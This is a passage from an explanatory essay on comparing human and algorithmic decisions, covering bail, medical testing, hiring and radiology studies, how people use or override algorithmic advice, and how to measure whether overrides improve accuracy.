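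cost = false negatives + *ℓ* × false positives

Suppose that in 1,000 cases the staff make 30 false negatives and 100 false positives, while the algorithm makes 20 and 130. If both errors are equally bad, *ℓ* is 1 and the staff do better, with 130 errors to the algorithm's 150. If a false positive is only a fifth as bad as a false negative, *ℓ* is 0.2 and the algorithm does better, with a weighted total of 20 + 26 = 46 to the staff's 30 + 20 = 50. They tie when *ℓ* is one third. Comparing them on plain accuracy means setting *ℓ* to 1, even if nobody in the organisation believes the two errors are equally bad.

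The people responsible for the policy should set the weight of a false positive relative to a false negative before they see the results. Otherwise, anyone who favours the person or the algorithm can look for a weight at which that side does better. If they cannot agree on a weight, an analyst can report the range of weights for which each side is better. In this example, the algorithm is better whenever a false positive is less than a third as bad as a false negative. Ben-Michael and colleagues provide a statistical test that finds such ranges and leaves the remaining weights undecided.

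### Test cases and equal rates

To guard against overfitting, the builders should set some cases aside at the start for testing. Obermeyer and colleagues trained their new algorithms on two thirds of the data and reported results only for the other third. If circumstances are changing, the most recent year of cases is a better test than a random third because the algorithm will have to decide future cases. If the builders adjust the algorithm after seeing its test results, they need new test cases.

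The test must also withhold from the algorithm anything that happened after the decision. A hospital record may list a drug that a doctor prescribed because she had already diagnosed a heart attack. A model with access to that entry will seem to predict the diagnosis very well, but it will do much worse on a patient who has just arrived. The fairest record of the staff's judgment is usually the decisions they made at the time, with the patient or applicant in front of them. A questionnaire based on old files leaves out some of what they knew.

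Finally, the people and the algorithm should approve or release the same share of cases. Otherwise the more cautious side can look more accurate than it is, as with the diagnostic rules. An analyst can rank the test cases by predicted risk and move the threshold until the algorithm releases as many people as the judges did. She can also hold the number of crimes fixed and compare how many people each side would jail.

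Comparing people and algorithms at equal rates also settles most arguments about how to weigh the two kinds of error. Suppose that the judges and the algorithm each jail 300 of the same 1,000 defendants, but the algorithm's 300 include ten more people who would have committed a crime. They must then include ten fewer people who would have behaved. The algorithm makes fewer errors of both kinds, so it does better however the errors are weighted. The organisation still needs to weigh them to decide how many people to release.

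### Selective outcomes

In bail cases, court records show whether a released defendant committed a crime, but nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done. Outcomes that exist only for cases decided one way are *selective outcomes* ("selective labels" in the literature). Admissions committees have the same problem with the applicants they reject.

The gap matters when the algorithm would release a defendant whom the judge jailed. The judge may have jailed him for something the data don't record, such as threatening a witness in the courtroom. An analyst who assumes he would have behaved like released defendants with similar records would then count a dangerous release as safe and give the algorithm credit for it.

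The records have no such gap when the judge released a defendant whom the algorithm would jail, because they show what the defendant did after release. An analyst can therefore avoid guessing by starting with the defendants whom lenient judges released and using the algorithm only to choose more of them to jail. She can then compare the outcome with the results of stricter judges who released the same number.

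Here is an invented example, in which a court assigns defendants to judges at random.

| Per 1,000 defendants | Released | Reoffenders among those released | Reoffending rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges | 900 | 135 | 15.0% |
| Lenient judges, after the algorithm jails 200 more | 700 | 75 | 10.7% |
| Strict judges | 700 | 91 | 13.0% |

The lenient judges release 900 defendants, of whom 135 reoffend. The algorithm ranks those 900 by risk and jails the riskiest 200, who include 60 of the reoffenders. That leaves 75 reoffenders among the 700 people still released. The strict judges also release 700 people, of whom 91 reoffend. At the same release rate, the algorithm's choices lead to 16 fewer reoffenders, or about 18% fewer.

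The strict judges showed some skill. If the court had picked the extra 200 people at random, it would have removed about 30 of the 135 reoffenders. The strict judges had 44 fewer reoffenders than the lenient ones, and the algorithm removed 60.

The comparison depends on several assumptions:

- The lenient and the strict judges see similar defendants. Random assignment makes this likely, but it fails if one judge always works on Saturday nights, when the cases are different.
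- A released defendant behaves the same way whichever judge released him. This fails if the strict judges also order more drug tests or electronic monitoring.
- The builders did not use these defendants to fit the algorithm.
- Recorded reoffending is the right target, and the police detect it equally well in both groups.
- There are enough cases. With only 1,000 defendants in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of 16. With 10,000 in each group, a difference of 160 would be hard to explain that way.

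Even if all of this holds, the lenient judges helped choose the 700, because they had already jailed 100 people. If they had good reasons that were not in the file, the algorithm's result depends partly on their private information. The example supports using the algorithm to choose whom else to jail, but gives weaker support for letting it decide every case. It also cannot show what would happen if the court released more than 900 people.

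### Bail in New York and heart attacks in emergency departments

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) applied this approach to real bail decisions. They had records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and they set aside about 200,000 of those cases for a final test. Their algorithm used the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, but not race. Under state law, judges were supposed to consider only whether the defendant would return to court, so the main outcome the algorithm predicted was a missed court date, which the paper calls "crime" for short.

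In one simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime in this sense by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Gains appeared for every category of crime, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve them while also reducing racial disparities. The judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then missed a court date.

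Those headline figures are less certain than the lenient-judge comparison. They assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. The researchers also used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to check the result without that assumption. The algorithm still did better, but this check covers only the range between lenient and strict judges. Judges may also care about things the target leaves out, such as a defendant's job or children. Most importantly, no court used the algorithm. The simulation assumes that its ranking is followed, but real judges would override some of its recommendations.

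In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) studied how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. The missing outcome is the test result for untested patients. But an untreated heart attack often causes problems later, so the researchers could check whether untested patients went on to have serious heart trouble or die. These events are an imperfect substitute for a test, since a small heart attack may go unnoticed and a patient may die of something else.

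The doctors tested many patients whom the algorithm rated as low-risk and who gained nothing from the test, and they failed to test high-risk patients who later became seriously ill. Making both mistakes suggests that they were ranking patients badly. If they had only been too cautious, they would have tested too many people at every level of risk, and a higher threshold for testing would have solved the problem. Instead, they seemed to rely on too simple a picture of risk and to give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain.

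The researchers then used a natural experiment similar to the lenient-judge comparison. Some hospital shifts test more patients than others, and patients do not choose their shift. Comparing patients from high-testing and low-testing shifts confirmed the pattern, so it is unlikely that doctors left high-risk patients untested just because they knew those patients were safe. A hospital that cut testing for everyone would save money on the low-risk patients but harm some of the high-risk ones.

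### A randomised trial of algorithmic advice

Past cases cannot show how people will respond to advice they have never received. Ben-Michael and colleagues studied how a judge responded to an algorithm's advice in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The Public Safety Assessment uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail, which the defendant must pay to go free, or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The judge received the recommendation in a randomly chosen subset of cases and made the final decision in all of them.

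With this design, you can compare the judge alone, the judge with the algorithm, and the algorithm alone. The first two are easiest to compare because random assignment makes the two groups of defendants alike. Each group should contain about the same number of people who would behave if released on a signature bond. So if the judge releases 15 more of those people in one group, she imposes needless cash bail on about 15 fewer in that group.

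Suppose, per 1,000 defendants, the judge alone releases 600 who behave and 150 who commit a crime. With the algorithm's advice, she releases 615 who behave and 145 who commit a crime. The advice prevents 5 false negatives and 15 false positives, so she makes 20 fewer errors. This calculation doesn't require knowing what the people on cash bail would have done or how many errors the judge makes in total.

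This works only if the recommendation affects the defendant's behaviour solely through the judge's decision. It would fail if the judge told defendants their scores and some behaved differently as a result. The recommendation in one case must also not influence the judge's decision in another. The researchers used only first arrests to make that more plausible.

In the trial, the advice did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, so there was no evidence of augmentation, let alone synergy. She disagreed with the recommendation in about 30% of cases when she had not seen it and about 25% when she had, so the advice had a small effect on her decisions, but her error rate stayed about the same.

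The algorithm alone is harder to assess because it never made the final decision, but the researchers could compare its recommendation with the judge's decision in every case. In the 943 cases that the judge decided without advice, she and the algorithm agreed on 659, so who decides makes no difference in those. In another 195, the algorithm recommended cash bail but the judge chose a signature bond, and the records show how those defendants behaved. In the remaining 89, the judge imposed cash bail against the algorithm's recommendation, so it is unknown how those defendants would have behaved on a signature bond.

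An analyst can therefore work out the best and worst possible results for the algorithm. The best result assumes that it was right in all 89 unknown cases. If 53 of the other 195 defendants misbehaved, the judge and the algorithm would then each have made 142 errors in the cases where they disagreed (53 + 89 for the judge and 195 − 53 for the algorithm). If fewer than 53 misbehaved, the algorithm would have made more errors than the judge even on this assumption. Ben-Michael and colleagues use a more refined version of this reasoning that also draws on the cases the judge decided with advice.

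The researchers found that the algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judge, whether or not the judge saw its advice. Its error rate was significantly higher for missed court dates and for new violent crimes, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would have behaved without it. The researchers also tested a large language model in the judge's place, and it did worse too.

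However, the algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. The result is therefore evidence against the recommendations as the county had set them up, but the same scores might have done better with a higher threshold for cash bail. The error rate also weights both kinds of error equally, which puts a harsh algorithm at a disadvantage. A county that considered a missed violent crime ten times as bad as needless cash bail could reach a different conclusion.

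The trial's definition of an error is also limited. A decision counts as correct if it matches what the defendant would have done on a signature bond, so cash bail is correct for someone who would have committed a crime either way, even though it prevented nothing. And because some defendants pay the bail and go free, the trial is less informative about jailing people than the New York study is.

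The two studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of algorithm. In New York, researchers built a machine-learning model from hundreds of thousands of local cases and compared it with judges at the same release rate. The Dane County researchers tested a simple score with a fixed and fairly harsh rule attached. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so the judge's good result in Dane County doesn't show that judges usually improve on an algorithm.

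## How people use algorithmic advice when they have the last word

The Dane County trial followed one judge and one simple score. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 420 papers on people who did a task with generative AI, which produces text or images. On average, people did better with the AI than without it (augmentation, *g* = 0.53), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (no synergy, *g* = −0.35).

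Hedges' *g* puts results from different experiments on a common scale. One experiment may count correct diagnoses while another grades essays, so the raw scores are not comparable. Hedges' *g* divides the difference between two average scores, *M*₁ and *M*₂, by the standard deviation *s*, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average:

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

The factor *J* is slightly below 1 and corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate the difference. With 20 people in each group, it is 0.98.

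Suppose people working alone average 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. If *g* is 0.53, people with the AI average about 75. Now suppose the AI alone averages 80 in another experiment with the same standard deviation. If *g* is −0.35, people with the AI average 76.5.

The comparison with the better of the person or the AI alone draws on only 54 experiments, while the comparison with people alone draws on 451. Researchers who test the AI alone may also choose different tasks from those who don't. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight experiments with unusual results, the shortfall shrank from 0.35 to 0.20. The estimated gain over people alone may be somewhat too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. That can happen when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished, although a second test found no sign of missing studies.

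OpenAI models selected the papers and extracted the numbers. An Anthropic model then rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the selection decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and it found no wrong averages or sample sizes. The researchers also checked 30 papers per stage themselves, which they regard as a sanity check. Even if a check of 30 papers finds no errors, as many as one paper in ten could still have them. The researchers' 2024 analysis, which they did by hand on almost entirely different studies, gave a similar result, and this is more reassuring.

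### Who is better alone

In a 2024 analysis of mostly older systems, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with an algorithm's advice did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were more accurate than the algorithm to begin with. When the algorithm was the better of the two, people with its advice did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the algorithm alone.

The hotel reviews and bird pictures show how much people's results depend on knowing when to trust the AI. People alone got 45% of the reviews and 19% of the pictures wrong, and the AI got 27% of each wrong. If people's errors are unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two will be right on 1 − 0.45 × 0.27 = 88% of the reviews and 1 − 0.19 × 0.27 = 95% of the pictures, and someone who always knew whose answer to take could reach those scores. With the AI's advice, people got 90% of the bird pictures right,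 which is close to that limit. On the reviews, they would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave.

Organisations usually introduce an algorithm for tasks where they expect it to do better than their staff, and on those tasks giving staff the last word tends to reduce accuracy.

The two analyses differ on what helps. In the 2024 analysis, neither explaining the AI's answer nor showing its confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 one, people gained more over working alone when the AI explained its answer, but Vaccaro and colleagues report no such link with synergy. This may be because explanations persuade people to accept more advice, both good and bad, which helps them if the AI is better than they are but cannot make them better than the AI.

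In 2026, experiments that gave the person and the AI different parts of the task showed more augmentation and synergy than other experiments. In 2024, only three experiments had fixed such a division in advance, too few for a clear result. The 2026 findings are exploratory because the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways.

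### Rejecting an algorithm after it errs

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject an algorithm in favour of a person who predicts less well. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, traced it to seeing the algorithm make mistakes.

In the first experiment, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They predicted how well real past students had done, using facts such as test scores and work experience, and a statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Three groups first practiced on 15 cases. One group saw the model's results, another saw their own, and the third saw both. A fourth group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

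The model was more accurate than people in all five experiments. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and 90–97% larger when they ranked American states by airline passengers. Of the participants who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better. Yet this group as a whole was less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform. Even those who saw it do better were less likely to bet on it, although in one of the four experiments that tested this, the difference could have been due to chance.

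Participants forgave their own mistakes more easily than the model's. In the first experiment, people who skipped the practice rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, while people who had seen only the model's results rated it at 2.49. The matching drop in confidence in their own predictions, from 2.70 to 2.47, was smaller and could have been due to chance.

These participants had to choose one final decision-maker for all ten students. A loan officer who sees advice case by case can follow or override it each time, and that freedom seems to make algorithms more acceptable. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its predictions even slightly. A manager might therefore let staff override the system simply to get them to accept it.

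### Failing to catch the worst advice

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) measured the benefit and drawback of letting people adjust the recommendations they receive. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted American pupils' rank in a maths test from a short profile. They could take recommendations from a statistical model or from another person, and they knew both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to accept the recommendations, while the other could adjust them.

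Participants who had to accept the recommendation chose the model 66% of the time, and those who could adjust it chose the model 73% of the time. So participants showed no general aversion to algorithms. They never saw how accurate the recommendations were, which may be why the model's mistakes did not put them off. They also chose between two advisers, rather than between an adviser and their own judgment.

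The right to adjust raised the average error of the predictions slightly, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. The participants were poor at spotting bad advice. They adjusted 60% of the worst quarter of recommendations, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, and 64% of the others. Their adjustments averaged 9.6 percentiles for the worst recommendations and 11.3 for the rest.

The likely reason is that the participants had the same information as the model. A recommendation was far off when a pupil did much better or worse than the profile suggested, and participants could not tell from the screen when this had happened. An expert with more information might do better. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch an algorithm's worst mistakes should therefore ask what information the doctors will have that the algorithm lacks.

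Sele and Chugunova also found signs of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated system without checking it enough. Participants adjusted the model's recommendations as often as they adjusted another person's, but by smaller amounts, even though the two sets were almost identical.

High rates of agreement are weaker evidence of automation bias. Catalonia uses a tool called RisCanvi to predict whether prisoners will reoffend, and staff can confirm or change its assessment. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, staff agree with the tool 96.8% of the time, although its predictions of reoffending are right only 18% of the time. But if the tool rates most prisoners as low-risk, and most of those do not reoffend, careful staff would also agree with it in most cases. A better test of automation bias is how often staff agree with the tool when it is wrong.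 The researchers suspect that the design of such systems encourages agreement, because staff see the tool's assessment before recording their own.

### Making less effort

People may also check advice less carefully when they believe that it is good. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, built a formal model of this problem. A simple version of the reasoning starts with an algorithm that is right with probability *q*. Checking its advice costs a worker some effort *c* and catches a share *d* of its mistakes, and each mistake she catches is worth *v* to her. Checking is then worthwhile only if

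(1 − *q*) × *d* × *v* > *c*

If the algorithm improves from 75% to 85% accuracy, it makes 40% fewer mistakes, so a worker has less reason to check its answers and may stop. The final decisions can then get worse. Suppose she corrects 60% of the first algorithm's mistakes and spoils none of its correct answers. Together they get 75 + 15 = 90% right. If she stops checking once the algorithm reaches 85%, only 85% of the decisions are right.

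Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés and decided whom to interview. The right answers depended on the applicants' scores in a maths test. Some recruiters had no AI, while others had one that was either 75% or 85% accurate. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé. In *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post on the experiment, Collins (2024) calculated the accuracy of the recruiters' decisions from the paper's results.

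| Recruiters | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | – | 72.3% |
| With the weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| With the better AI | 85% | 74.4% |

The recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it. They were right so much less often that they must have overridden it in at least one case in ten, and their overrides made the decisions much worse. If they were paying less attention, the problem was that they overrode the AI carelessly, not that they deferred to it too much. Collins concludes that an employer should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them alert.

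The experiment gives only weak support to the idea that a better AI leads to worse decisions. The two groups with AI were almost equally accurate. The recruiters with the weaker AI did significantly better only on a measure based on their confidence in each decision, and that result barely passed the usual test of significance. The researchers had also described the two AIs in different words, which might explain the difference. Collins doubts that the difference would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the finding on time and effort.

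### Giving advice the wrong weight

Even someone who studies the advice closely can give it the wrong weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues ran an experiment that varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information that the AI lacked. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not.

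Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors by the radiologists, who gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information.

To see how the errors work, suppose that one patient in ten has a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow on the scan that makes the disease six times as likely relative to its absence. The odds become 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. The AI then flags the scan, and on its own that flag would also multiply the odds by six. What she should now believe depends on how much the flag adds to what she has already seen:

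- The AI may have noticed something unrelated to the shadow. She should then multiply by six again, which gives odds of 36 to 9, or 80%.
- The AI may have reacted mostly to the same shadow. The flag might then multiply the odds by only 1.5, which gives 9 to 9, or 50%.

A radiologist who ignores the overlap will arrive at 80% in both cases. If she also discounts the AI and multiplies by two, she will arrive at 57% in both, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second. Ignoring the overlap and discounting the AI are errors that can partly cancel out, but she needs a different weight in each case, and she cannot tell from a single number such as "85% likely" how much of the AI's evidence she already has.

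*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) calls the underweighting of AI advice "automation neglect". Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the radiology experiment, told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes discount valid AI findings and sometimes defer to the AI too much. Telling all radiologists to trust the AI more therefore would not solve the problem. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is usually better to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI.

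### Learning from one-sided feedback

Feedback could teach people how much weight to give an algorithm's advice, but they often see outcomes for only some decisions, and overriding the advice can prevent them from finding out whether it was right. As a result, what they learn about the advice is biased.

Suppose an algorithm recommends lending to 100 applicants. The loan officer lends to 80 and refuses the other 20. Eight of the 80 default. Of the 20 she refused, 18 would have repaid, but nobody will ever know that. She therefore sees eight cases in which the algorithm was wrong, but none of the 18 in which it was right and her refusal was a mistake.

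The same gap can make an algorithm look too good. If she refuses everyone the algorithm would refuse, she never learns which of them would have repaid, and its refusals will all seem correct. She finds out only when she overrides the algorithm and lends.

Missing feedback could also reinforce algorithm aversion. When an applicant the algorithm recommended defaults, a loan officer may trust it less and refuse more of the applicants it recommends. She then has fewer chances to see it proved right. Full feedback would not necessarily prevent this, since Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the result of every practice case and the participants still lost confidence in the model.

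A change in how often people accept advice is therefore hard to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracks nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year.

They may have learned that the AI was usually right. They may also have become less willing to disagree with it, since the number of scans each of them read per month nearly doubled. Patient mortality did not change, which is some evidence against serious harm, but many errors in reading scans are not fatal.

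The radiologists also differed greatly, with some rejecting half of the AI's positive findings and others accepting nearly all of them. A patient's care after the AI flags a clot can therefore depend on who is on duty. Giving every radiologist the same advice did not remove this variation, which is the same kind of noise that the insurance company found among its underwriters.

### Advice in courts, admissions and child protection

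Most of these experiments had no consequences for a real defendant or applicant. Field studies show that advice can change real decisions, but the effect depends heavily on the form of the advice.

Kentucky judges already had a prediction of each defendant's risk when, in June 2011, the state began recommending that they not require money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared decisions about these defendants before and after the change, using high-risk defendants, who received no such recommendation, as the control group. Decisions without money bail became 50% more common among low- and moderate-risk defendants.

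The policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which Albright estimates they had previously used in about 80% of cases. After accounting for this change, she finds that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

She also looked at people facing minor charges who had no previous convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors. Judges can easily see that such people are low-risk without an algorithm. Yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for this group too, so new information is unlikely to fully explain the increase.

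Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected the judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, people may blame her, but if she followed a recommendation, some of the blame falls on whoever designed it. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it, and the judges may also have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted. Either way, an organisation that turns a score into a recommendation influences its staff in a way that the score alone did not.

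Kentucky judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, according to a finding by Albright cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes research by Stevenson and Doleac on sentencing in Virginia, where higher risk scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. Judges there were still lenient towards young defendants with high scores, which may reflect the judges' values rather than doubt about the predictions. They also used the scores less over time.

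Lee and colleagues ran an experiment at a selective American university during its 2022 admissions round. They built two models that were about equally accurate but were trained on slightly different past data. Each model scored every applicant's chance of admission from 1 to 10. The scores differed for 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants, by about two points on average. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which score the admissions officers would see. If the officers relied heavily on the scores, they should have admitted applicants more often when they saw the higher of the two.

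Showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 1.1. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect in percentage points, but only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a rise of 1.1 points would still matter to an applicant, increasing their chances by more than a quarter.

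The admissions scores were also a weaker kind of advice than Kentucky's recommendations. The university used them to help officers decide which files to read first or look at again, and the scores came with no recommendation to admit or reject. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters. The experiment compared two scores, so it cannot show whether having a score at all changed the officers' decisions.

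Some of the best evidence that people can correct an algorithm comes from child protection, where hotline staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Lee and colleagues describe a study by De-Arteaga and others in which these workers were less likely to follow the algorithm when the risk score on their screen was wrong. They overrode it even when they needed a supervisor's approval. Sele and Chugunova found the opposite among their students. One likely reason is that hotline workers have details of the report that the score leaves out, while the students had only the model's inputs.

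Lee and colleagues also cite research by Cheng and others on hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases were sent for investigation. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. People with the last word can therefore substantially change who is investigated, but the smaller gap does not by itself show that the workers identified more of the children in danger.

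## Measuring whether overrides improve decisions

To find out whether overrides improve decisions, an organisation has to count how many correct the algorithm's mistakes and how many replace its correct answers with wrong ones. The override rate only shows how often people disagree with the algorithm.

### The break-even point

Take a decision with two options, such as granting or refusing a benefit. Let *A* be the algorithm's accuracy, *o* the share of cases in which a person overrides it, and *q* the share of those overrides that hit an error. Reversing a wrong answer makes it right, and reversing a right answer makes it wrong. Overrides therefore add *oq* to the accuracy and take away *o*(1 − *q*):

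final accuracy = *A* + *oq* − *o*(1 − *q*) = *A* + *o*(2*q* − 1)

The last term is zero when *q* is 50%. When *q* is lower, overrides reduce accuracy, and more overrides reduce it further. Here are the results for an algorithm that is right 80% of the time and a person who overrides it in 10% of cases.

| Share of overrides that hit an error | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20% (overriding at random) | 74% |
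| 40% | 78% |
| 60% | 82% |

If an algorithm gets 20% of its answers wrong, random overrides will hit an error 20% of the time. Someone whose overrides hit an error 40% of the time is twice as good as chance at spotting the algorithm's errors, yet she still makes the decisions worse. If she overrides 100 of 1,000 answers, she can point to 40 mistakes she corrected, but it is easy to overlook the 60 correct answers she spoiled.

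A more accurate algorithm is harder to improve on. At 80% accuracy, the odds that a given answer is wrong are 1 to 4, so to justify an override, a person needs evidence that is at least four times as likely to appear when the algorithm is wrong as when it is right. At 95% accuracy, the odds are 1 to 19, and the evidence has to be at least 19 times as likely. A hunch that justified overriding last year's model may not justify overriding a more accurate one this year. But if the algorithm's calibrated confidence in a particular answer is only 55%, fairly weak evidence is enough.

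Final accuracy alone does not show how good the overrides were. The recruiters were right 74.4% of the time with an AI that was right 85% of the time. If they overrode it in 20% of cases, the AI was wrong in about 24% of those cases, but if they overrode it in 40%, it was wrong in about 37% of them.

With more than two options, a person can replace one wrong answer with another, so the algorithm must be wrong in more than 50% of the cases she overrides for her to break even. If she finds the right answer in only half of the overrides where the algorithm is wrong, the break-even share is two thirds.

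### When one mistake is worse than the other

To account for unequal harms, let *B* be the benefit of correcting an error and *C* the harm of reversing a right decision. The average override then gains *qB* − (1 − *q*)*C*, which is positive when

*q* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose an algorithm recommends sending a patient with chest pain home, and a doctor overrides it by ordering a test. If missing a heart attack is nine times as bad as an unnecessary test, *B* is 9 and *C* is 1, so the override is worthwhile when *q* is above 10%. Out of 100 such overrides, perhaps 15 find a heart attack and 85 do not. The doctor is usually wrong, and her overrides produce 70 fewer correct answers than following the algorithm would have. But they also produce 15 × 9 = 135 units of benefit, which outweighs the 85 units of harm from unnecessary tests.

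If the algorithm instead recommends a test and the doctor cancels it, *B* is 1 and *C* is 9, so she has to be right more than 90% of the time. A hospital that calculates one success rate for all her overrides may draw the wrong conclusion about both kinds.

A doctor cannot justify every cautious override by pointing out that a missed illness does more harm than an unnecessary test. If the algorithm's builders already accounted for that difference when they set the threshold for testing at 10%, the patients it would send home have a risk below 10% based on the recorded facts. To test one of them anyway, the doctor needs a reason to think that patient's risk is higher.

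Overrides can also be good on average even when one kind is bad. Of the doctor's 100 extra tests, 50 might have followed a specific worry and found 14 heart attacks, while the other 50 followed a vague unease and found one. The second group's success rate is 2%, well below the 10% threshold, so she would do better to stop making those overrides.

### Judges who override a risk score

In bail cases, an analyst cannot just count successful overrides, because only released defendants have the chance to miss court or be rearrested. Angelova and colleagues found a way to measure the effect of overrides in a large mid-Atlantic US city. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. In each case, the judge received a report with a recommendation and two risk scores, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detention for the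 16% of defendants with the highest score for a new arrest.

The judges released 54% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have detained, and detained 12% of those whom it would have released. Overall, they overrode 18% of the recommendations.

A judge may override the algorithm only because she prefers a different release rate. To remove the effect of that preference, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge is stricter than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order, the people she releases will misbehave exactly as often as the people the algorithm would release at her rate. Any difference in misbehavior therefore comes from how the judge and the algorithm rank defendants.

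This still requires an estimate for defendants whom the algorithm would release but the judge jailed. The researchers made it in three steps:

1. They took all defendants with a risk score at or below some cutoff. For each judge, they calculated what share of this group she released and what share of the released people missed court or were arrested again.
2. They drew a straight line through the judges' results and extended it to an imaginary judge who releases the whole group. This works because the court assigned judges almost at random within each shift, so they saw similar defendants. Some real judges released nearly everyone in the group, so the line did not have to extend far.
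3. They repeated this for other cutoffs, which gave them the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

The algorithm recommended releasing about 84% of defendants, and at that release rate the line gives a misconduct rate of 13.8%. If a judge also released 84% of her defendants and 16% of them misbehaved, her misconduct rate would be 2.2 percentage points higher than the algorithm's.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points at the same release rates, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though the true share could be as low as about 40%. The share who did worse than the algorithm was still at least 87% when the researchers extended the lines only as far as the most lenient judge and made no assumption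 about the remaining defendants. The later journal version by Angelova and colleagues has the same 90% and 10%.

The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released misbehaved. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone, which suggests that the people they jailed were no riskier than the people they freed. The difference between the two rates could be due to chance. Releasing everyone would still have increased total misconduct, because more people would have been free. Per 1,000 defendants, about 147 would have misbehaved instead of 132, but 170 more would have avoided jail.

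In this city, the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Any who pursued aims that the target leaves out would have failed at the task the law gave them, though perhaps not because they predicted badly. The results were similar when the researchers counted only new arrests or only violent ones. When they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

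The judges also had little chance to learn anything that wasn't in the report. They generally decided before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. A judge who questions defendants and hears from both lawyers may have more to add.

The judge in the Dane County trial tended to do better than the algorithm, which seems to contradict these results. But Ben-Michael and colleagues studied only one judge, who may belong to the skilled minority, and the county's harsh threshold put its algorithm at a disadvantage. Angelova and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing decisions at equal release rates. Their algorithm was also better to follow, because the city had developed it on local defendants and it was almost as accurate as a machine-learning model. The trial's advantage is that, unlike their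 study, it did not have to extrapolate to hypothetical judges.

The two studies also addressed partly different questions. In *Man and machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, Dyevre (2026) separates whether algorithms predict better than judges from how they affect judges' decisions. Dyevre concludes that the effects on bail and sentencing have been modest at most. A court whose algorithm predicts better than its judges can therefore still gain little from it, because the judges override it so often.

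### What separated the better judges

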